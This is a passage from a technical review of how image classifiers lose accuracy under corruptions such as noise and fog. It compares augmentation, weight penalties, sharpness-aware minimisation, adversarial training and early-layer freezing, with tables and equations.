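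| Augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Mixup | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| RandAugment | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| AutoAugment | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.4 | 3.9 |

Three of the five helped at least as much on the new corruptions as on the old ones, so the gains on ImageNet-C don't come only from tuning to that benchmark. This is consistent with the correlation that Mintun found, because a corruption can be unlike those in ImageNet-C and still be close to one of the augmentations.

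AugMix gained only 3.9 points here, against 12.2 in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues trained for half as long and used the standard PyTorch module, which alters images but omits the consistency term. The starting points also differ, since the ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6 in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues and 76.7 elsewhere, with about the same clean error. A gain of three or four points is thus no larger than the difference between two nominally identical networks from different laboratories.

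The correlation with distance also does not explain what makes two corruptions similar. Mintun describes the similarity as perceptual, but salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look alike to people, and training on one did not improve performance on the other. A distance helps predict transfer only if it reflects differences that affect the network.

### Stable and unstable channels

Yang and colleagues looked for robust features inside the network instead of in the image. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, which respond to different patterns. If $z$ is a channel's output for a clean image $x$, and $\hat z$ its output for the corrupted image $h(x)$, they score the channel by

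$$\frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-h(x)\|},$$

the change in the output relative to the change in the image. A low score means that the channel is stable. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable features shrank from the early layers to the later ones under all 15 corruptions.

They then tested whether stable channels make the network robust. For each corruption, they ranked the channels in the network's first stage by stability, switched off either the stable or the unstable half, and trained a new linear classifier on top with clean images. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller when the stable half remained. Because switching channels off is an intervention, this is better evidence than a correlation. But they selected the stable channels using the same corruption they tested on, so some advantage was expected. A small gap can also result from low accuracy on clean images.

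Their remedy starts from the same idea. Early in training, it selects a stable set of first-stage channels, keeps the more stable half of them, replaces the rest with flipped and reshuffled copies of that half, and then freezes them all. This lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. In a ResNet-18, selection alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the copies raised it to 34.8%. Across eight random seeds, the full method scored between 34.2% and 37.6%. The effect of selection alone is small compared with this spread, so the remedy's success is weak evidence that stable channels are important.

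The remedy also shows the limited transfer that Mintun warned of. Yang and colleagues found stable channels using images with added noise and altered contrast, both of which occur in ImageNet-C. When they combined the remedy with eight existing augmentation or regularisation methods, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell by a further 2.6 to 4.9 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, it barely changed (−0.3 to +0.9 points).

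### Embeddings that move closer together

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, one version of CLIP recognised only 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images, according to *BATCLIP* (2024). *Uniformity First* (2025) found that simple rewordings of the class descriptions that CLIP compares with each image could not recover the lost accuracy. It tried 80 sentences per class, as well as sentences that mentioned the corruption. This suggests that the problem lies in the image embeddings.

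Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, examined how corruption changes these embeddings. They measured how far each class's average embedding lies from the average of all images (the variance between classes) and how far images lie from their own class's average (the variance within classes). Both shrank as corruption became more severe, which they call variance collapse, and the embeddings of different classes became more similar. Across 76 conditions on CIFAR-100, the variance between classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98.

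Their explanation rests on the fact that CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so a part that encodes fog leaves less room for the class. In their simplified model with two classes, the class signal has squared length $\|\mu\|^2$, and irrelevant content such as the background contributes $d_{\text{irr}}$. Corruption of severity $s$ adds a shift $s\delta$, which is the same for every image, and random noise that contributes $s^2d_{\text{noise}}$. With many images, the two variances approach

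$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{T},\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}{T},$$

where $T=\|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\|\delta\|^2+s^2d_{\text{noise}}$ is the total. The invented values $\|\mu\|^2=20$, $d_{\text{irr}}=60$, $\|\delta\|^2=15$ and $d_{\text{noise}}=5$ show what happens.

| Severity $s$ | Between classes | Within classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
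| 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both variances fall, as in the measurements. But the ratio between them, which indicates how well the classes stand apart, falls much less and doesn't depend on $\delta$. A shift common to all images moves them closer together without mixing up the classes. It can still cause errors by moving every image towards the description of one class, but the variances don't measure that. The correlation of 0.98 therefore makes the variance between classes a good indicator of damage, but it doesn't establish that the fall in this variance causes the errors.

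Bao and colleagues also used this idea to improve accuracy on several sets of corrupted images. While the network is in use, they adjust a small set of its weights to increase the variance between the classes it predicts. In their model, the adjustment works by reducing the weights on the common shift and, if the predictions are reasonably accurate, increasing those on the class signal.

### When a feature accounts for a failure

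If reliance on texture or fine detail caused the failures, networks that rely on it less should be more robust, whether or not their training images were altered. Yang and colleagues cite a large-scale evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), as showing that several assumptions of this kind do not hold. AlexNet chose shape about twice as often as ResNet-50 in the conflicting pictures, yet its mCE is higher, at 100 against 76.7. On relative mCE, which removes ordinary errors, AlexNet does slightly better, at 100 against 105. Comparing two networks can therefore support or contradict the texture account, depending on the measure.

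Saying that a network fails under noise because it relies on features that noise destroys only restates the failure, unless those features have been identified in another way. The cue-conflict test does this because it contains no corrupted images. A network's sensitivity to narrow stripes is nearly a restatement of its sensitivity to noise, but the frequency account also predicted a separate fact, that noise training would harm performance in fog. The scores for stable channels and the variances of CLIP's embeddings come from the corrupted images themselves. They show where in the network the damage appears, which can help with repairs, but they don't explain why the network was vulnerable.

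Finding a feature inside a network doesn't show that the network's decisions depend on it. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, changed the texture of the background in photographs and traced the effect through image classifiers. Recognisable traces of the change appeared in several blocks of channels, but in many images their contributions to the final score partly cancelled. In one network, weakening a fixed group of units by 10% made the background matter more for one choice between classes and less for another. These effects were only a few ten-thousandths of a unit in the network's output scores, but they show that a group of units can have more than one role.

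Experiments with Stylized ImageNet partly explain why training selects texture. Changing the training images raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 22% to 81%, while the architecture and number of weights stayed the same. ResNet-50 can therefore use shape, and its preference for texture comes at least partly from training on photographs in which texture is nearly always a reliable guide to the object's class.

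## What penalties on weights, sharpness and sensitivity achieve

A developer who can't change the training photographs can still add a penalty that changes what training favours. Drenkow and colleagues list under-regularised optimisation as the third factor, which implies that stronger penalties would make networks fail less. But standard training for image classifiers already includes some regularisation, so it isn't obvious what "under-regularised" means.

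### Explicit penalties and implicit preferences

The most common explicit penalty is weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

The penalty strength usually used for ResNet-50, $\lambda = 0.0001$, does not stop the network from fitting its training set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA with this default, and the networks still classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly.

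The optimiser also biases training towards certain solutions, even without a penalty in the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, tends towards simple solutions. Adam, a popular alternative, adapts the step size for each weight separately. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on artificial data drawn from Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes that passed closer to the data than necessary, while Adam learned a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam was also more accurate under certain distribution shifts and on datasets with spurious correlations.

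Neither Adam's preference nor that of Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update about equally strong in all directions, is better in general. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which one added pixel is a spurious feature. Muon learns the digit and the pixel at the same time, whereas SGD mainly learns whichever is more dominant, so SGD does better when the pixel is faint and Muon does better when it is bright.

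So a network could be under-regularised because its penalty is too weak or because its optimiser favours the wrong solutions. A stronger penalty may not correct the second problem. To show that a weak penalty causes the failure, an experiment has to find that strengthening it, with the same network and training images, shrinks the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on corrupted ones. The census experiment by Aaronson and colleagues came close to such a test, and a stronger penalty helped in Texas but not in California. On the shifts where Miller and colleagues' line fits, changing the regularisation only moved models along the line.

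### How the penalty chooses between two classifiers

Suppose every training sign is either "stop" ($y=+1$) or "give way" ($y=-1$), and a linear classifier receives two numbers, shape $=y$ and colour $=3y$. Its score is $w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{colour}$, and the sign of the score is its answer. To fit every example with a margin of one, the weights must satisfy

$$w_1+3w_2\ge 1.$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this condition. Of these, a penalty on squared weights selects (0.1, 0.3), while a penalty on the sum of absolute weights selects (0, 1/3). The table shows the scores that both pairs give a stop sign, along with those of a classifier that uses only shape.

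| Weights | Undamaged | Colour lost | Shape lost | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3), squared penalty | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1/3), absolute penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0), shape only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If darkness removes the colour, the classifier with the squared penalty still gives the right answer, though a little noise could now flip it. The classifier with the absolute penalty has no other feature to use. Spreading the weight over both features therefore helps if either one is lost. It doesn't help when colour indicates the wrong class, as it might in another country, because both penalties put most of the weight on colour.

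Only the classifier that ignores colour would still work after that change, and neither penalty selects it. Its squared weights add up to 1, ten times the minimum. Both penalties favour colour because its values are larger, regardless of whether colour will remain predictive. Dividing all the colour values by nine would not change the information in the data, but the absolute penalty would then select shape alone. A penalty cannot identify the spurious feature, so someone has to supply that knowledge through the data, the choice of features or the loss.

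### Weight penalties and the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) supplies it through the loss. It requires group labels, such as "waterbird on land", and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and uses these weights in the next training step. This takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training.

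The method is weak when a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and little is left to improve in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also trained with much stronger weight decay, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they kept the default penalty and stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

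| Data and regularisation | Worst group, ordinary loss | Worst group, group DRO | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, default | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
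| MultiNLI, default | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

With default regularisation, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made very little difference on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. Combined with a strong penalty, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA and lowered average accuracy by about one point. Early stopping lowered average accuracy more, by up to four points.

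Under the ordinary loss, the strong penalty lowered worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. A penalised network can no longer fit every training example, and errors on the rare ones raise the ordinary loss least. Accuracy on the worst group therefore fell to 35.7% even in training. The penalty brings training and test accuracy closer together within each group. Whether this benefits the rare groups depends on the loss, so weak regularisation can't be the whole cause of their high error rate.

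The penalty also didn't close the gap equally for all groups. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they chose using validation data. This term is larger for small groups, so training gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three points.

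Weight decay does not help every network. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty left BERT's worst-group accuracy similar or worse, and only early stopping improved it. Sagawa and colleagues also found, in later experiments with reweighting, that stronger regularisation lowered worst-group error and raised average error in over-parameterised models, but had little effect on either in small ones. Small models already fail to fit some examples, so they need a penalty less. This is some evidence that spare parameters and weak regularisation do harm in combination, at least when the loss gives rare groups extra weight.

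All these results concern spurious features and groups labelled in advance, so they don't show that weight decay helps with blur or fog.

### Looking for flat solutions

Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

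$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

Two solutions with a single weight can both have zero loss, one at the bottom of the curve $50w^2$ and the other at the bottom of $0.5w^2$. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, but with $\rho=0.1$, the new objective is 0.5 at the first and only 0.005 at the second.

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it in two steps. It first moves the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$ along the gradient, then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights:

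$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update needs two gradients, which doubles the cost of training.

Changing the weights in a random direction would take less computation than following the gradient, but it reveals much less. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a ResNet-34 classified 72.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Moving every weight up or down by 0.0001 at random barely changed that, but moving them by the same amount in the directions given by the gradient lowered accuracy to 62.2%. When the changes were 0.001, random ones still left accuracy intact, while those that followed the gradient lowered it to 22.2%. Random changes have so little effect because, with millions of weights, a random direction is almost at right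 angles to the steepest one.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improves accuracy on ordinary test images. For example, it lowered one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a bound on the loss on new data, but they derive the bound only for data from the training distribution, so it does not cover changes such as fog in the images.

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested SAM and seven variants on shifted data. They report an average relative gain of 4.76% for SAM over Adam, or 3.4 accuracy points. Most of this gain came from one dataset of handwritten digits whose pixel values were all higher in the test, where accuracy rose from 85.0% to 93.9%. When they rotated the digits by 60 degrees instead, accuracy rose only from 25.3% to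 26.1%, which is within the variation between runs. They also ran SAM with a learning rate ten times Adam's, so sharpness was not the only difference.

Other results also leave the role of flatness in doubt. Schapiro and Zhao cite earlier work by Wen and others in which low sharpness alone did not account for all of SAM's benefits. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that SAM generalised much better than SGD when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on other data, including corrupted images. The experiments also used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units during testing as well as training and averages the resulting predictions. Adding this second form of regularisation harmed performance on the unfamiliar data for both optimisers, more so for SAM.

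### When the same function can be flat or sharp

A more basic objection is that sharpness depends on the particular weights as well as the function they compute. Consider a network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=a\max(0,bx)$, that should output 1 for the input 1. It does so with $a=b=1$ and also with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, and both versions give the same output for every input. But increasing $b$ by 0.1 changes the output for the input 1 to 1.1 in the first version and 2 in the second. The squared error rises to 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second, so the second solution is much sharper.

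Adaptive SAM (ASAM) addresses this objection by making the allowed change in each weight proportional to the weight's size. Increasing $b$ by 10% then gives an output of 1.1 in both networks. This removes one arbitrary feature of the measure, but it isn't evidence that flatness in the weights protects against changes in the image.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, offer an argument for such a link. A unit with weights $w$ receives an image $x$, and a corruption adds $\epsilon$ to it. Then

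$$w^\top(x+\epsilon)=(w\circ\xi)^\top x,\qquad \xi=1+\epsilon/x,$$

where $\circ$ and the division work pixel by pixel. If a pixel darkens from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the effect on the unit is the same as if the pixel had stayed at 0.5 and its weight had shrunk by 20%. A network that tolerates such changes in its weights should therefore tolerate some changes in its input.

Their method, data augmentation via multiplicative perturbation (DAMP), multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 at each training step and minimises the average loss:

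$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\omega\circ\xi)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|_2^2.$$

DAMP takes about as much computation as ordinary training. The argument behind it has a gap, however, because the multiplier that imitates fog depends on the fog and the image, whereas DAMP draws its multipliers without regard to either. Trinh and colleagues assume that robustness to the simulated changes carries over to real corruptions, and rely on experiments to test this.

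The table gives error rates in per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These are plain averages over all corruptions and severities, not divided by AlexNet's errors. The last column gives the average minus the error on clean images.

| Method | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Extra error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 38.1 |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 37.0 |
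| ASAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 36.1 |
| DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 34.8 |

DAMP reduced the harm from corruption without improving the network in general, and it helped about as much on the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. This is the kind of evidence that would support the claim about weak regularisation, but DAMP removed less than a tenth of the extra error. The gains were smaller still in a 2026 comparison on ImageNet-C, described in the next section, where SAM gained 0.6 points and DAMP 2.2. Dropout is itself a regulariser, so these figures compare different kinds of regularisation. They don't show how much regularisation helps compared with using none.

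The gains were larger for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. After 200 epochs (passes through the training set) with only basic augmentation, its average error on nine difficult test sets was 79.6% with dropout and 72.2% with DAMP. When training included Mixup and RandAugment, which alter the training images, the errors were 62.4% and 60.7%, a difference of only 1.7 points. DAMP and the altered images seem to correct some of the same weakness, so a network that looks under-regularised with one training set may not with another.

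On CIFAR-100, Trinh and colleagues also compared DAMP with training on one corruption at a time. Training on zoom blur gave a lower average error than DAMP but made the network worse on clean and brightened images, while DAMP improved accuracy on every corruption. Adding random numbers to the weights, instead of multiplying the weights by them, helped only slightly, so it is not enough for a network to tolerate just any change in its weights.

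Developers may also want robust weights for use on analogue chips, which save energy by storing weights as physical conductances that are never exact. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with random noise in its weights. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 47.1% to 61.4% when the test included strong noise, but lowered it from 79.3% to 77.1% when there was no noise. SAM did better than noisy training when the noise was weak but worse when it was strong, because large uphill steps led to places where the gradient almost vanishes. Training against a disturbance in the weights clearly helps with that disturbance, but its benefit for corrupted images is indirect and, in Trinh and colleagues' measurements, much smaller.

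### Penalising sensitivity to the input

It may be more direct to penalise how strongly the output reacts to the image. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the rates at which a network's outputs change with its inputs, and a Jacobian penalty adds

$$\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\|\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x}\Big\|_F^2$$

to the loss, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For a linear classifier with one output, the Jacobian is simply the weight vector, so this is the squared penalty from the road-sign example. In a deep network, the two differ, because a network can have large weights and still react weakly around its training images.

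The Jacobian penalty acts only at the training images. A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, but computing that constant exactly is impractical for a large network. Researchers therefore usually work with an upper bound. If $\sigma_{\max}(W_l)$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch a vector, and the units between layers do not amplify differences, then

$$L\le\prod_l\sigma_{\max}(W_l).$$

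If each of 20 layers stretches the distance between inputs by a factor of at most 1.1, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 6.7. Raising the factor to 1.5 raises the bound to over 3,000, although the true constant may be far lower. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, reviews many ways of limiting the constant, through the weights, the gradients, the type of unit or the architecture, and notes that most earlier research on them was empirical.

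An orthogonality penalty constrains shrinking as well as stretching. It adds

$$\lambda\sum_l\big\|W_l^\top W_l-I\big\|_F^2,$$

which is zero when every layer preserves all lengths and angles. Shrinking matters because a layer that squeezes two different signs together makes them hard to tell apart later. Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, used a cheaper alternative. After each pass through the training data, they reset any stretching factor outside a narrow band around 1 to the edge of the band. They also limited batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales signals inside the network and would otherwise undo the constraint.

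On ImageNet, the two changes together lowered the error of ResNeXt-101, a large network, from 19.39% to 18.89%. On ImageNet-C, they lowered its error at all five severities. Without them, the error ranged from 30.56% at the mildest severity to 70.65% at the strongest. Jia and colleagues made both changes at once in this test, so we can't tell how much the weight constraint contributed.

Stability training penalises the difference between a network's output for an image and its output for a slightly altered copy. This is a weaker constraint than a low Lipschitz constant because it limits the network's sensitivity only to the changes that the developer has chosen. AugMix includes a penalty of this kind, though most of the method's benefit came from the altered images.

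### Adversarial training against ordinary damage

Adversarial training replaces the chosen alteration with the most harmful one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For a very small radius $\varepsilon$ and $p=2$, the inner maximum is close to

$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2,$$

so the method then acts like a penalty on sensitivity to the input. It resembles SAM, with the worst-case change made to the image instead of the weights.

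Adversarial training can make a network more accurate on common corruptions if the radius is small. Many researchers had believed that it did not help, but Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, suspected that the usual radius was too large. That radius is 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white. A ResNet-18 trained with it scored 73.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly less than with ordinary training. With a radius of one step, it scored 82.7%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best radius of each type. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

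| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, limit on each pixel | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, limit on total change | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy fell from 20.5 points to 10.2, the largest effect of any penalty on corrupted images in this section. The effect is surprising because common corruptions alter an image far more than the small changes used in training.

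Low sensitivity may not be the reason for the gain. Kireev and colleagues also penalised the input gradient directly, which should have the same effect as adversarial training if the approximation above holds, but they found that it helped only to a limited extent. The radius that works best is evidently too large for the approximation to hold. Adversarial training also changes the images the network learns from, so it could count as a remedy for a narrow training domain as much as for weak regularisation.

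Training with Gaussian noise in half the images of each batch gave 85.0% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, more than adversarial training. With noise in every image, accuracy was 80.5%, because the network adapted to noise of exactly that strength and had a higher loss on images with less. The test includes Gaussian noise, which favours noise training. Noise training lowered average accuracy on weather and digital corruptions, whereas adversarial training raised the average for every category of corruption. Every method that Kireev and colleagues compared lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast, which belong to the weather and digital categories.

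The benefit almost disappeared on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100. The best adversarial training reduced the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy only from 39.1 points to 37.9, even though Kireev and colleagues had again searched for the best radius.

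## How robustness rises and falls during training

A network can be more robust halfway through training than at the end. Most of the results so far describe finished networks, so they don't show when robustness was lost. The timing can help identify the cause, because the data, the loss and the optimiser affect a network differently early and late in training.

### Networks learn smooth functions first

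Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. They call this tendency spectral bias.

Their explanation concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of many linear pieces, and its component at a high frequency $k$ depends only weakly on the weights. If $\tilde h(k)$ is the remaining error at frequency $k$, training changes it at a rate of order

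$$\left|\frac{d\tilde h(k)}{dt}\right|=O(k^{-\Delta}),$$

where $\Delta$ is at least 1 and depends on the direction in the input space. Fast waves also need a steep function and therefore large weights, which gradient descent builds up only gradually.

Slow functions are less sensitive than fast ones to small changes in the input. If the input moves by 0.01, a sine wave of height 1 and frequency 5 changes by at most 0.31, but one of frequency 50 can go from peak to trough, a change of 2. A network might therefore tolerate noise better early in training, before it has learned the fast components.

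Rahaman and colleagues took handwritten digits from two classes and added a wave to the labels, so that each label also depended on the overall brightness of its image. When the wave was fast, the error against the true labels fell early in training, then rose as the network fitted the wave. A slow wave harmed performance more, because the network learned it at the same time as the digits.

"Frequency" here means how quickly the output changes as the image changes, not how narrow the stripes in an image are. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured it in image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found the same bias. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. We therefore can't predict from spectral bias alone when robustness to fog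 or noise should fall.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling, or at least doesn't rise much, after the network has fitted its training set. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the error on attacked test images falls until partway through training and then rises, even as the error on attacked training images keeps falling. The table gives this robust test error in per cent, for attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

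| Data | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The CIFAR-10 minimum came shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. Smoother schedules didn't prevent the later rise, and their minima were higher.

The effect is large enough to have distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues stopped the older method at its best point and got 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Using the test set to pick the best point makes a method look better than it is, but early stopping also helps without the test set. With a smaller network, Rice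 and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a stopping point with 46.9% error, against 46.7% for the best point.

On this smaller network, three other remedies did worse than stopping early. The final robust error was 55.2% with the best strength of weight decay, 49.1% with Mixup and 48.8% with random patches of the training images masked. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier and also stopping early, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

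Excess parameters don't seem to be the cause either. Rice and colleagues varied the width of the network and found a gap between the best and final error at every width, but the widest networks had the lowest errors at both points. Longer training and extra parameters both make the training set easier to fit, but here longer training eventually raised the error while extra parameters lowered it.

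Robustness to attacks can also increase long after a network has fitted its training data, as Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report for ordinary training in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They link this to the linear pieces that make up the network's function. Late in training, the boundaries between pieces move away from the training examples, which leaves the function smoother near those examples. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same delay in a small network for handwritten digits and in two language models. Results on attacks therefore give no general rule about when robustness is lost, and they can't be used to infer when robustness to corruptions changes.

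### Shallow layers under corruption

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the outputs of individual layers of a ResNet-50 and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe all made the accuracy gap much smaller in deep layers such as the 40th and 49th, but barely changed it in the first and tenth layers.

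Yang and colleagues infer that the shallow layers are a bottleneck. The probes don't establish this, because the network's output comes from its last layers, where the remedies narrowed the gap without visibly changing the shallow layers. But the probe results do suggest intervening in the shallow layers, which hasn't been tried.

Yang and colleagues then compared each layer's features for clean images with its features for corrupted copies at various points in a ResNet-18's training. They used a similarity score that is high when both sets of features arrange the images in the same way. In the shallow layers, similarity was highest early in training and then declined, more steeply for stronger corruptions. In the deeper layers, it fluctuated without a clear trend. An estimate of how much information the features of clean and corrupted images share followed a similar pattern.

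A layer could respond similarly to clean and noisy images because it has learned little of use from either, so high similarity doesn't establish robustness. A freezing experiment gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues copied the shallow weights from an early, middle or late point in training, fixed them, and retrained all the other layers. When they perturbed the images, the loss rose steeply with the late weights, even though the deeper layers had been retrained, and more gently with the early weights.

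They turned this into two training methods. One stops updating the shallow layers at an early epoch while the deep layers continue training. The other saves a copy of the shallow layers' weights early, restores it after further training, and gives those layers a much lower learning rate from then on. The table compares both with other methods for a ResNet-50, showing accuracy on ImageNet-C in per cent. VOneNet puts a model of the brain's early visual cortex in front of the network, and the Gabor layers use filters of a fixed mathematical form.

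| Training | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | |
| Gabor layers | 37.5 | −1.7 |
| SAM | 39.8 | +0.6 |
| VOneNet | 40.3 | +1.1 |
| DAMP | 41.4 | +2.2 |
| Early halt | 42.5 | +3.3 |
| Reset | 43.1 | +3.9 |
| Reset, stronger recipe | 46.5 | +7.3 |

The table supports a gain of 3.9 points from resetting. The 7.3-point gain in the last row can't be credited to resetting alone, because that row also uses a stronger training recipe and the table has no result for the recipe without resetting. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images and about 37 points lower on corrupted ones, so resetting recovers about a tenth of the loss. If robustness does decline in the shallow layers, either that decline accounts for only a small part of the failure or these methods mostly fail to repair it.

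The gains often come with lower clean accuracy and don't always carry over. Yang and colleagues combined each of the two methods with five existing forms of augmentation or regularisation on ImageNet. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell by 0.9 to 3.5 points in all ten combinations, but on the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar it rose in six. Clean accuracy fell by about two points in nine of the ten. On ImageNet-100, errors fell on both benchmarks for all five architectures tested, though by widely varying amounts. For real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average score for labelling each pixel rose by only 0.1 points with one network and 0.7 with another.

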